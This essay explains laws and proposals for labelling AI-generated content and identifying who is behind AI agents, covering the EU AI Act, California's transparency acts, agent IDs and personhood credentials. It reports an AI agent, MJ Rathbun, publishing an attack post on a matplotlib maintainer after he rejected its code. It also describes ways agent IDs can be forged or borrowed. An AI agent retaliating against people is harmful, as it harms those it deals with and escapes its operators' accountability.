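Under the AI Act, a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that closely resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that people would wrongly take for genuine. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. Lin's flooded station would count even if no such flood ever happened, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Films, satire and other evidently creative works still need a disclosure, but it may take a form that does not spoil the work.

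People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so a student who posted the clip for fun would have no duty under this article. A news channel that used AI to make the same clip would have to label it as AI-made, but the label would not have to name who ordered it.

Deployers must label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless two conditions hold. A human must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects a real review that includes checking the facts, so a quick look at the grammar does not count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes any substantive change after the editor has approved the text.

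In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission also says that the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be publicly available and easy to find. The holder may be a company, an individual or a post such as editor-in-chief, and the details may go in the website's terms and conditions. The Act itself requires only that someone hold the responsibility.

A newspaper website might use AI to summarise an article about a town council's decision. If nobody reviews the summary, the newspaper must label it as AI-generated, but Article 50(4) does not require it to name a responsible person. If an editor checks the summary and the publisher takes responsibility, the newspaper can drop the AI label but should make the publisher's details public. The newspaper may provide both, and other media laws may require its name anyway, but Article 50(4) treats a responsible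 person as a substitute for the label. This makes sense if the aim is reliable news, since a reader with a complaint needs a publisher more than information about the software, but it does little for a reader who only wants to know whether a machine wrote the text.

### California's hidden marks

The California Legislature has twice changed its *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), known as SB 942, before most of it has had time to work. The act was due to apply from 1 January 2026. AB 853 postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, rewrote much of the original.

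SB 942 covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and required their providers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, abolished both the threshold and the label requirement less than two months after they came into force. Senator Becker, who introduced both laws, gives his reason for removing the label in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). He argues that visible labels imply that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true.

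The hidden mark remains compulsory in images, video and audio, as far as it is technically feasible. Text needs no mark. The mark must contain, or link to, the following:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

California requires the provider's name, which the EU's Code only encourages. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Bontcheva and two colleagues who worked on the Code call the European rules "aligned" with California's. That is fair for the general method of hidden marks and free checking tools, but not for the rules on naming the provider.

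California's lawmakers also tried to keep labels from publicly identifying users. SB 942 divided data about a file's origin into two kinds. "System provenance data" described the type of device or service that made the file, or the file's authenticity, and could not reasonably be linked to a particular user. "Personal provenance data" contained personal information, or details of a device or service that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. Providers had to offer a free checking tool that revealed the system data and withheld the personal data.

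AB 853 then removed information inside a digital signature from the personal category. The law defines such a signature as identifying the user or entity that vouches for the signed information, so this change allowed for people who want credit for their work. SB 1000 dropped the term "personal provenance data" but still treats personal information separately. The checking tool may now reveal it only if the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that nobody can withdraw the information from copies already in circulation.

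The unique identifier makes the separation less complete than it looks. The law does not specify what the identifier must identify. If each file gets its own identifier and the provider records which account requested each file, the provider could trace Lin from her video, although a member of the public could not.

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect standard marks, show users which AI system made the content, and not knowingly remove the marks. Sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the hidden mark. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must by default mark genuine recordings with the manufacturer's name, the device and the time, but need not name the photographer.

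### Company names and missing users

| Regime | AI origin | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, visible label** | Yes | Not required | No |
| **China, hidden label** | Yes | Yes: name or code of the AI company and of the platform | No, but the AI company must keep logs if it supplies a file without a visible label |
| **EU, machine-readable mark** | Yes | Optional in the Code, but often evident from the signature or checking tool | No |
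| **EU, deepfake label** | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| **EU, unreviewed public-interest text** | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| **EU, reviewed public-interest text** | Not required | The publisher or editor responsible should be public | Only if the user is also the responsible person |
| **California, hidden mark** | Yes | Yes: the provider | Only with the user's consent |

Labels often name the company whose tool made the content, but seldom the person who used it. China and California require the company's name or code, though not in the visible label. The EU does not require either. The only rule here that requires a publicly responsible person applies to text that needs no AI label.

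A company's name can still help. Someone whose voice appears in a fake recording can complain to the provider, which may be able to find and suspend the account behind it. The provider can't do this if the user downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer, because there was never an account to suspend. Even when the provider finds an account, its holder may have been working for someone else.

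#### Actions that leave no file

All three regimes cover content that people can read, see or hear, but much of what an AI agent does produces no such content. The European Commission states that Article 50(2) does not require marks on web requests, browser actions, or messages between agents that no human sees. Source code is also exempt.

The email to the chemical supplier is a borderline case. Article 50(2) applies in principle because the email is text for a human reader. But free-form text cannot carry metadata, and the Code exempts very short text from watermarking. The Code clearly requires a watermark only above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, and a two-sentence order for twenty kilograms of reagent would fall below that.

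If the agent logs in to the paint maker's account and fills in the order form instead, there is no content to mark. The supplier receives only a row in its order database showing the customer, product, quantity and delivery address.

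## The case for identifying who is behind an agent

When an agent orders a reagent through a customer's account, the order has no label showing that an AI placed it, and the supplier still ships the reagent. Someone may have to pay for that order, explain it or stop the next one. Supporters of identification want a duty to make that person traceable, separate from the duty to disclose the AI.

The American law professor Frank Pasquale proposed separate rules for telling people they face an AI and for identifying who is behind it. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, sets out four laws for the people who build robots and AI systems, in place of the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for the robots themselves. Two of them concern jobs and arms races. The other two are that AI should not "counterfeit humanity" and that it must always indicate the identity of its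 creators, controllers and owners.

Pasquale's reasons for these two rules have little in common. He argues against counterfeiting by asking whether people want to live in a world where they cannot tell a human from a machine. In an interview, Brooklyn Law School's *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (2021), he added that feelings such as anger, sympathy and loss depend on having a body, so it is dishonest to build software that appears to have them. *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (Onians, 2019) reported that his example of counterfeiting was Duplex, Google's telephone program. Naming Google on the call would not have solved that problem, because a voice that says it is calling from Google sounds like a Google employee.

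The rule about creators, controllers and owners concerns punishment. Pasquale told Onians that "we know how to punish people but we don't know how to punish machines", so he wanted every autonomous drone, car, social media bot and share-trading program to be attributable to a person, or to a corporation made up of persons.

He also expects the rule to prevent some harm, because fewer people will start projects that might escape their control if every system must have a designated responsible party. He thinks such projects could be as dangerous as unregulated work on engineered viruses. Some systems will change after release as they interact with people and other machines. Pasquale wants their original creators to limit how the code can evolve and to build in a record of what influenced it. Anyone who hacks or disables those limits would become responsible for what follows. Ben Shneiderman,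 who reviewed the book in *Humanizing Automation* (Issues in Science and Technology), takes the rule to mean that the makers and owners of a self-driving car remain answerable for its failures.

Pasquale's reason doesn't justify his whole rule. A court can punish someone whose name was in a sealed file, so accountability alone doesn't require an AI to show the name to everyone at all times. The rule also requires more names than most recipients could use. The email to the chemical supplier might have to list the software company, the procurement firm, the IT contractor and the paint maker. But a company's name may not be enough. Pasquale complained to Onians that regulators fine companies like Facebook but never make any individual pay or go to prison.

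### An ID for each running agent

In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues worked out what an agent would have to carry for others to trace it. People who receive the Article 50(1) notice still "may not know with which AI system they are interacting". This matters even before anything goes wrong, because some systems are easier to hijack than others, and a recipient who knew they were dealing with one of these could check the agent's work or refuse to deal with it.

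They propose an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is a running copy with one user and one history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. The ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a two-part string, which for the purchasing agent might be "ordermate:48213". Every copy of the software shares the first part, and the second is unique to the instance. The attributes are facts attached to that string, much as maintenance and incident records are attached to an aircraft's tail number.

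An attribute can be almost anything that helps a recipient or an investigator, including the name of the company that runs the system for its users. For a first trial, the researchers suggest three:

- a system card, which is a document describing the system and how it performed in tests
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the agent that created this one and of any agents it has created

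The list does not include the user's name. The researchers think including it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent deals with critical infrastructure. Otherwise, the ID identifies the company that runs the system, and that company can look up the user's account if it has kept the records.

Such a fine-grained ID can make connected orders look unrelated. If Tuesday's and Thursday's orders for reagent come from two chat sessions, they carry different IDs, even if the same person typed both requests. Under the proposal, a saved session keeps its ID when the user reloads it, but nothing links the sessions if the user pastes the old conversation into a new one. To catch this, the company would have to compare what its customers type in different sessions, which the researchers would consider only for high-stakes uses.

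The links between agents are most useful when one agent delegates to others. The researchers imagine a user whose agent creates several more, possibly run by different companies, and directs them to make scam phone calls. Each caller gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police go to the companies that ran the callers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

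The researchers concede that the police might find the same user through internet addresses. By their cautious estimate, IDs would save investigators time in this case but not let them do anything they couldn't do before. The scammer could also choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without IDs.

They therefore recommend only limited experiments where agents can have a large effect on the world, chiefly in moving large sums of money and contacting people. A payment service, for example, could slow down requests from agents without an ID but should still serve those agents. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues describe identifiers that indicate "whether and which" agents are involved in an interaction, and they again call for more study rather than immediate adoption. The International AI Safety Report also describes such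 schemes as immature.

Agent IDs could spread without a law requiring them. Secure web connections became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked them. Large companies could encourage the use of IDs in a similar way by avoiding unidentified agents. Getting started is difficult because agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, helps the first company that installs it, even if no other company uses it.

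### Altered, forged and borrowed IDs

The clerk at the chemical supplier also needs to know that an ID is genuine. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues describe three attacks and a possible defence against each:

- **Tampering.** Someone alters the ID on its way to the recipient, perhaps to remove a link to past incidents. Encrypting the connection, as most websites already do, protects against this.
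- **A forged ID.** An attacker invents an ID and claims that a reputable company issued it. If the company signs its IDs digitally, the clerk's software can detect the forgery, provided it can check that the signing key belongs to the company.
- **A real ID on the wrong agent.** An attacker copies the genuine ID of the paint maker's agent and attaches it to an order from his own. The signature is still valid, so something has to tie the ID to one particular message. The researchers suggest borrowing a method from C2PA, the standard for recording a file's origin, which binds a signed statement to a single piece of content.

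An ID can pass all these checks and still be wrong because its author made a mistake. The checks only show who wrote the ID and which agent it belongs to. The researchers noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the system card. An ID that linked to the card would have given recipients an outdated description.

Outside certifiers could check such information, but they can be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checking. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

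Owners might also lend their IDs, or use them to obtain goods for someone else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. If police treat an ID as proof, they could accuse the paint maker of placing an order that someone else placed with its stolen ID. A small business might lack the expertise to show where the ID system went wrong. The researchers therefore say an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

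Their design also assumes that a company runs the agent and can issue the ID. When people run agents on their own computers, no such company exists. For these cases, the researchers suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically, but they leave the details to future work.

### From the agent to a person

Connecting an identifier to someone a court can summon takes a further step, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. This means checking who a person or company is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions.

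Some benefits come before any harm occurs. Passengers are more willing to get into a stranger's car if a ride-hailing company has verified the driver's identity. Similarly, a supplier that knows whom to pursue for payment may be more willing to accept an agent's order. Identity binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

Identifying who is behind an agent also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. The researchers mention someone who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music with software and streaming it from fake accounts. An AI notice on every track would not have shown that one person controlled all the accounts.

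Existing accounts can identify the people behind some agents. Banks verify their customers, so anything an agent does through a bank account can be traced to a known person. Many other services have only a pseudonym on file, and the researchers found no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other. There may also be several parties to record. If an employee's agent causes damage, the employee may share responsibility with the manager who reviewed the agent's actions and the company that employs them both.

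Unlike Pasquale's rule, identity binding also works if the name is withheld unless needed, for example by a trusted intermediary. Recipients might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Courts would still have a defendant, though defenders of anonymity object to anyone keeping a record of the names.

### When finding the person is not enough

A court has to know whose agent it was before it can ask whether that person was careless with it. Arbel and colleagues base their case for "thin" identity, which ties an agent to a human principal, on this need. They compare it to know-your-customer rules for banks, which tie transactions to identifiable people to detect fraud and money laundering. They add that a licensing system for medical or financial agents would also need thin identity, because patients and regulators would have to trace each agent to a licensed company.

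Even careful owners will probably resist having their agents traced to them, because anyone who uses an agent risks being held liable for what it does. Hiding is also easy, since starting another copy of a model takes far less work than setting up a shell company or stealing someone's identity.

In one version of the story about the household with the slow internet connection, a single malicious user gets an AI system to build a network of hijacked computers. That system starts fifteen copies of another company's model, which lure an innocent Claude agent into a trap. Claude's name appears in the logs, so investigators who relied on that name would start with Anthropic, although neither Anthropic nor its customer planned the intrusion.

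Arbel and colleagues also think that thin identity will often not be enough. The person responsible may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Or the owner may have taken reasonable care and could not have predicted what the agent would do. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would leave out the person who could most easily have prevented the killings.

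They therefore dispute Pasquale's premise that nobody knows how to punish a machine. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. To take any legally valid action, it would need its own digital certificate, traceable to its human owners. They argue that because an AI needs computing power and money for almost any goal, the AIs running the company would avoid conduct that might put its assets at risk, and would also keep the certificate away from AIs with different goals.

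This second part of the argument depends on what the authors call "thick" identity, the ability to tell apart AI agents with stable and coherent goals. They expect it to emerge over time, as badly run A-corps lose their resources and fail. This claim is much more speculative than the one about tracing owners. They think voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps. Someone who doubts that fines can deter software could still accept the requirement for a registered human owner.

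Knowing who is behind an agent doesn't settle who must pay for harm it causes. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability law for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. A victim might know which company developed the model and still have no claim against it.

### Rules that already ask for a name

American law required automated callers to identify themselves long before AI voices were convincing. Under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, a call with a prerecorded or artificial voice must begin by stating which business, person or other entity is responsible for it. A business must give its registered name, and the caller must also provide a telephone number. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company that makes calls with an AI voice must therefore give its name, but the rule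 does not require it to disclose that the voice is AI-generated.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose at the start of a call that it uses AI-generated technology. A year later, after a change of administration, the FCC had not adopted the proposal.

A case from January 2024 shows how much the naming rule depends on honest callers. Voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary election. The calls did not name the person responsible, and they displayed the phone number of a former state party official. Investigators used telephone companies' records to trace the calls to the Texas firm that had sent them, but it took a witness to identify the political consultant who had commissioned them, Steve Kramer. He admitted his role after a magician told NBC News that he had made the recording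 for Kramer. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million.

China requires both the company and the user to be identified. Companies whose public generative AI services could influence public opinion must file details with the Cyberspace Administration and undergo a security assessment. Rules in force since January 2023 also require companies whose services generate synthetic media to verify their users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and to stop unverified users from publishing. The government can thus find the company through its filing and the user through the company. These requirements do little to identify someone abroad who runs a downloaded model.

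American cloud companies nearly had a similar duty towards foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying the identity of foreigners who rent American computing power, because hackers were using it to attack American targets. The department's proposal, published three years later, would have required cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

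The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training, but left his own 2021 order in force. By mid-2025 the customer checks were still a proposal. If they had applied to the chemical order, they would have identified whoever rented the computers, who might have been the IT contractor rather than the paint maker.

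British regulators have so far concentrated on the companies that sell agents. On 30 October 2026, the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement through their shared forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as an outline of how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them. In a letter to ministers dated 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

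Eight days later Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority responded that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product (CMA, 2026). Meta must describe Muse clearly to customers, without misleading them or leaving out key information, and its terms must be fair.

This approach works well for Muse's customers, who know they are dealing with Meta. It is less useful to a shopkeeper who receives a strange order from someone's agent. Existing law may make Meta or the agent's user responsible, but the shopkeeper can't rely on that law until she finds out that the agent was Muse and who was using it.

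### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

The volunteer who rejected MJ Rathbun's code in February 2026 was in a similar position, except that no large company was behind the agent. Matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the changes. MJ Rathbun was openly an AI, so disclosure worked to the extent that the volunteer could apply that policy and close its request.

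The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. He replied publicly in the discussion of the code and on his blog, The Shamblog, and he could also warn other maintainers. He asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, so that he could understand what had gone wrong.

He couldn't find out whose computer the agent was running on, so he had no one to sue and no one to ask to take the post down or switch the agent off. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines, so OpenClaw's developers couldn't switch the agent off either. MJ Rathbun later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

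The operator eventually came forward but did not give a name. They described the agent as a social experiment and said they had run it on a virtual machine with its own accounts. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They did not explain why they had left it running for six days after the attack.

An ID issued by a model company would have worked badly here. Each company had handled only some of the agent's work, and the operator, who controlled the software, could have left the ID out. GitHub, the site where matplotlib keeps its code, could have helped more because the agent needed an account there to submit anything. GitHub's terms already require a human to take responsibility for an automated account and to supply a valid email address. That address might not have revealed the operator's legal name, but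 GitHub could have used it to pass on a message, and in his appeal the maintainer had asked only that the operator get in touch.

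## The case against letting disclosure become identification

The operator of MJ Rathbun used anonymity to avoid answering for an attack on a volunteer, but other people run automated accounts anonymously for reasons that American law protects. A civil servant might write a bot that posts every deadline her department misses. She can safely label the account a bot, but she could lose her job if she put her name on it. Free-speech lawyers accept that the state may sometimes require this label, but they object that enforcing the requirement can also force operators to reveal their names, even if no legislator intended that.

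### From a bot label to a name

*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) develops the argument by testing a hypothetical law against the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The law would require every automated account that interacts socially online to say that it is automated.

They first conclude that the First Amendment covers what bots post. The Supreme Court has held that the same basic principles apply to each new medium, including video games. Speech doesn't have to be original to qualify, and a programmer who can't predict her bot's next sentence is still using it to speak. The amendment also protects people who want to read the posts. Governments can still regulate bots, but their rules have to meet the usual constitutional tests.

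Requiring only a bare "I am a bot" would seem to pass those tests easily, since it removes no speech and names nobody. Lamo and Calo still classify it as compelled speech, because the state is making the owner say something she might have left out. An advertiser loses little by the disclosure, but an artist may lose the point of the work if it depends on readers wondering whether a person is writing.

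Anonymity has legal protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama demand the membership list of the local NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members had faced threats and economic harm after earlier disclosures. The court later struck down a ban on handbills that didn't name their issuer and, in 1995, an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign literature.

Enforcing the label can conflict with the right to anonymity. Lamo and Calo describe a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of them, who is running for re-election, suspects that the account is a bot and refers it to a prosecutor. Suppose the account's owner replies that she is human. She loses her anonymity whether or not this is true. If she is lying, the prosecutor needs her name to bring charges, and Twitter will have to supply it. If she is telling the truth, she has to come forward to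 prove it, even though she has broken no law.

Twitter or another trusted party could vouch that she is human without passing on her name, but the prosecutor would not have to accept that assurance, and the investigation could continue until her name came out. Lamo and Calo therefore want any labelling law to give people a way to show they have complied without giving up their anonymity. They also suggest penalties for falsely reporting someone as a bot to silence them.

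Courts sometimes order platforms to name anonymous speakers, usually after some checks. In defamation cases, many American courts require the plaintiff to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm to each side. Official investigations can face a less demanding test. Lamo and Calo cite a 2017 ruling that people who had anonymously reviewed their employer on Glassdoor, a jobs website, could lose their anonymity in a federal fraud investigation.

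The dispute has become harder to settle since 2019. Back then, an accused person could usually prove she was human by holding a conversation, because chatbots were bad at it. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a more recent experiment in which judges compared a person with a language model playing a humanlike character and picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

### What California removed from its bill

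Early drafts of SB 1001, California's bot law, would have produced many such disputes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018) analyzes the March 2018 draft, under which platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots, to investigate each report within 72 hours, and to decide whether to label or remove the account. The platforms would also have had to send regular reports to the state's Attorney General.

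The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018) first objected to the reporting system. In an April letter, it argued that people who want to silence their opponents have learned to exploit platforms' complaint systems. Their targets had included Muslim civil rights leaders, Vietnamese democracy activists and Black Lives Matter activists. A platform with 72 hours to decide would find it easier to label or remove an account than to investigate it. A false label would also do harm, because the label is meant to make readers treat the account differently.

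In a second letter, EFF (2018) added that platforms can't reliably tell which accounts are bots. They can look at internet addresses, mouse movements or the timing of keystrokes, but may misclassify people who use privacy software or dictate their posts. Some accounts belong to "centaurs", a human and a machine working together. EFF also warned that California might find the labelling duty hard to enforce without unmasking the people behind the bots.

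EFF later explained how this could happen even without a prosecutor. A label alone reveals no name, but a platform might demand proof of identity from anyone who contests a label. Platforms might also demand such proof because, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they would want to make sure that one person wasn't running a large number of accounts.

In a May 2018 post, EFF accepted that legislators might need targeted labeling rules for bots that try to sway voters on a large scale, because such bots can fake a public consensus. EFF wanted legislators to explain in each case why it mattered that a bot rather than a human was speaking.

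The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1950* (2018) would have required social media sites to label automated accounts and link each one to a natural person. It failed in June 2018.

That same month the California Legislature deleted SB 1001's reporting system, along with its 72-hour deadline and the reports to the Attorney General, and limited the ban to deception over sales and votes. In August it replaced the definition of a bot, which had depended on whether an account was designed to mimic a person's. EFF noted that an earlier version would have covered parody accounts that involved no automation. It called the final bill a crucial victory.

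In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2018) says the legislature went too far. He argues that platforms are best placed to deal with bots and that the state lacks the resources to do it alone. He would have given platforms more than 72 hours and had them suspend accounts instead of removing them, so that a person suspended by mistake could contact the platform and correct the error. But he doesn't explain how that person would show that they were human, so his compromise has the problem that Lamo and Calo identified.

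Weaver also replies to EFF that anyone with something to say about politics or a product can post it themselves, under a pseudonym. That is a fair answer to the owner of a bot, but it doesn't help someone who already posts under a pseudonym and is accused of being a bot.

### How much of the problem is left

The final law protects anonymous speakers much better than the early drafts did. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *Free speech fears about California's bot bill are overblown*, Calo asked whether a citizen whose bot criticises an official for failing to act on climate change would be breaking the law once the official ran for re-election. Under the enacted text she would not, as long as she believed what the bot posted, because the law requires an intent to deceive people about the content. She could also remove any doubt by adding the word "bot" to the profile.

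A human critic couldn't use that safe harbour without falsely calling herself a bot, but the intent requirement does help her. Whether she was a bot would matter only once a prosecutor had some sign of deliberate deception over a sale or a vote. The case would then resemble an ordinary fraud investigation, in which the authorities can already seek a suspect's name. Platforms also have no duty to label her, so the law doesn't make her appeal against a label.

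The law gives a person no procedure for proving that she is human without identifying herself. A prosecutor can also hardly prove what an account's owner intended without finding out who the owner is. But nobody appears to have enforced the law, so there is no known case of anyone being identified under it.

The argument is stronger against broader rules. Assembly Member Wilson's 2025 bill would have removed the intent requirement, so a plausible accusation that an account was an unlabelled bot could have been enough to start an investigation. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is broader still, but it mostly avoids the problem because it puts the duty on the provider. A regulator can test whether a product gives the notice without asking who is behind any particular account.

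### Proving that one is human without giving a name

Lamo and Calo wrote that no mechanism existed for verifying that someone is a person without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe one. A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. For the politician's critic, it could work like this:

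1. She shows an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that she is a person, perhaps a passport or a tax number. The issuer checks that it has not given her a credential before and then gives her one, which she keeps on her phone.
2. When a platform asks whether she is human, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal which one.
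3. Her phone also gives the platform a pseudonym that she uses only there. If she tries to open a second account, the platform can recognise the pseudonym and refuse. Other platforms see different pseudonyms.

The issuer knows her name but doesn't learn where she uses the credential, while the platform sees what she posts without learning her name. The cryptography must prevent the two from linking their records, even if they work together. It doesn't stop other tracking, such as recognising her browser. Adler and colleagues also want several competing issuers, so no single body decides who counts as a person. Each person could then hold more than one credential, but not an unlimited number.

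Porcelli proposes a version using the digital identity wallets that EU member states must provide to their residents. An issuer checks the person's identity data and signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, as if signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person's browser uses up one token at each site that asks. The site can verify the issuer's signature, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell whose token it was.

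The aim is to let each person appear on a site as at most *k* visitors in a given period, ideally with *k* = 1. At *k* = 1, someone who wanted 10,000 fake accounts on a site would need the credentials of 10,000 people. The limit will hold only once wallets stop people from approaching the issuer under several pseudonyms. Hiding a visitor's network address requires separate software such as Tor.

A site learns less from either design than it might seem. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating account and then hand it to an AI to run a romance scam. Porcelli deliberately lets people send programs to act for them within their quota, and reports that users of an earlier system, Idena, rented out their keys. The credential shows that a person vouches for the account, not that a person writes the posts. The politician's critic can prove that there is a human behind her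 account, but so could somebody who runs a bot, so her proof only partly settles the dispute.

A victim also can't use a credential to find the person responsible. A platform can penalize someone who breaks its rules by suspending their credential and keeping them from coming back. But if an agent orders twenty kilograms of reagent and nobody pays, the chemical supplier learns only that some human vouched for the agent. The police can't get the name from the issuer, even with a warrant, because the issuer doesn't know which of its credentials was involved.

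Developers are applying the same cryptography to agents. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), it lets an agent present only the facts a recipient needs and keeps recipients from linking the agent's appearances in different contexts. The paint maker's agent could prove that it had permission to buy chemicals without naming the paint maker. The same feature would keep five suppliers from discovering that a poisoner had split an order among them. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) argues for unlinkable identifiers but concedes that people have used anonymity tools to distribute child sexual abuse material and move illicit money. It proposes a system that can revoke credentials, but presents revocation as only a partial answer.

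### Names kept on file

Supporters of identification reply that an intermediary can keep names on file and release them only through legal process. They also argue, as Chan and colleagues suggest, that agent IDs need to carry user data only where the stakes are high.

The free-speech objection is also weaker for much of what agents do, such as ordering a reagent, because it isn't political speech. American rules already require many products to carry the name of their manufacturer, packer or distributor. Lamo and Calo report that even in politics, the Supreme Court has upheld some naming rules, such as disclosure requirements for campaign advertisements and a Washington law under which the state releases the names of people who sign referendum petitions.

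Objectors answer that keeping the file is dangerous no matter who is authorized to open it. A government may want it for the wrong reasons, as Alabama did with the NAACP's membership list, and requiring a court order protects people only to the extent that courts refuse improper requests. Because of this risk, Adler and colleagues argue that a credential system must protect privacy even if a government forces services to hand over their records.

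The file may also leak. Age checks already create such files, and Porcelli cites a study of American states that require these checks. In that study, one company served more than 60% of the sites that checked ages, and it often required photographs of faces, government IDs and the address of the site the person wanted to visit.

Objectors also expect uses of the file to expand. In 2026, EFF reported that California's legislators had considered extending an age-check law to browsers and websites before the original law took effect. The pressure to expand is real, but the legislators dropped the idea, so expansion is not inevitable.

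South Korea tried keeping names on file nationwide. From July 2007, the largest websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post, typically by checking their name against their resident registration number. People could still post under a nickname, so the public did not see their real name, but the authorities could obtain it. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Google responded by disabling uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube.

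The rule was meant to reduce abuse, but it seems to have done so only slightly. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments made up 13.9% of all comments in 2007, and their share fell by 0.9 percentage points the following year. Daegon Cho and colleagues, who studied comments before and after the rule, found a clearer drop in swearing and other abusive language overall, but little change among the people who commented most.

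In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular Korean sites, in a country of about 50 million people. The data included names, telephone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. The real-name rule was only one reason the sites held this information. Many Korean sites had collected registration numbers before 2007, but the rule gave them a legal reason to keep verifying people.

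South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. The judges found no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts, partly because users could move to foreign sites. They held that this uncertain benefit did not justify the restriction on anonymous speech, and they pointed to the risk of leaks.

The Korean rule applied to people's comments, not to AI agents, and a simple comparison of two years cannot show how much abuse there would have been without it. Korea's experience is still a strong warning against registering everyone who speaks online through software. It is a weaker argument against keeping names for agents that move large sums or buy dangerous goods. Far fewer people would be on file, and a bank or supplier would already know many of them. The names would be kept to trace particular transactions, and a name on file helps more with that than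 it did with rude comments.

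## The case for one notice that does both, and how the two get confused

A name kept on file may help the police, but the clerk at the chemical supplier still doesn't know whose order she is reading. In paragraph 31 of its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission asks providers to design AI agents that disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". One line at the top of the email could state that the sender is an AI ordering for the paint maker.

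The Commission's reason is that people need to know where an agent's message comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. Its examples are agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate or conclude contracts, and buy things, most of which can create commitments for someone. A bank's chatbot doesn't need to name the bank, because the customer is already on the bank's website, but an email from an agent comes without that context.

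When a human go-between buys goods for someone else without saying so, many legal systems let the seller hold the go-between to the deal. A seller can't hold software to a deal, so the name of the person behind it matters more. A combined notice also adds little burden for the provider, since the agent has to give a notice anyway.

### A late addition

The draft that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation on 8 May did not include the sentence about the principal or otherwise mention the person the agent acts for. Its matching paragraph covered agents "designed to interact" with people. If a provider couldn't tell whether its agent would interact with people, the agent was to disclose that it was an AI wherever such interaction was likely.

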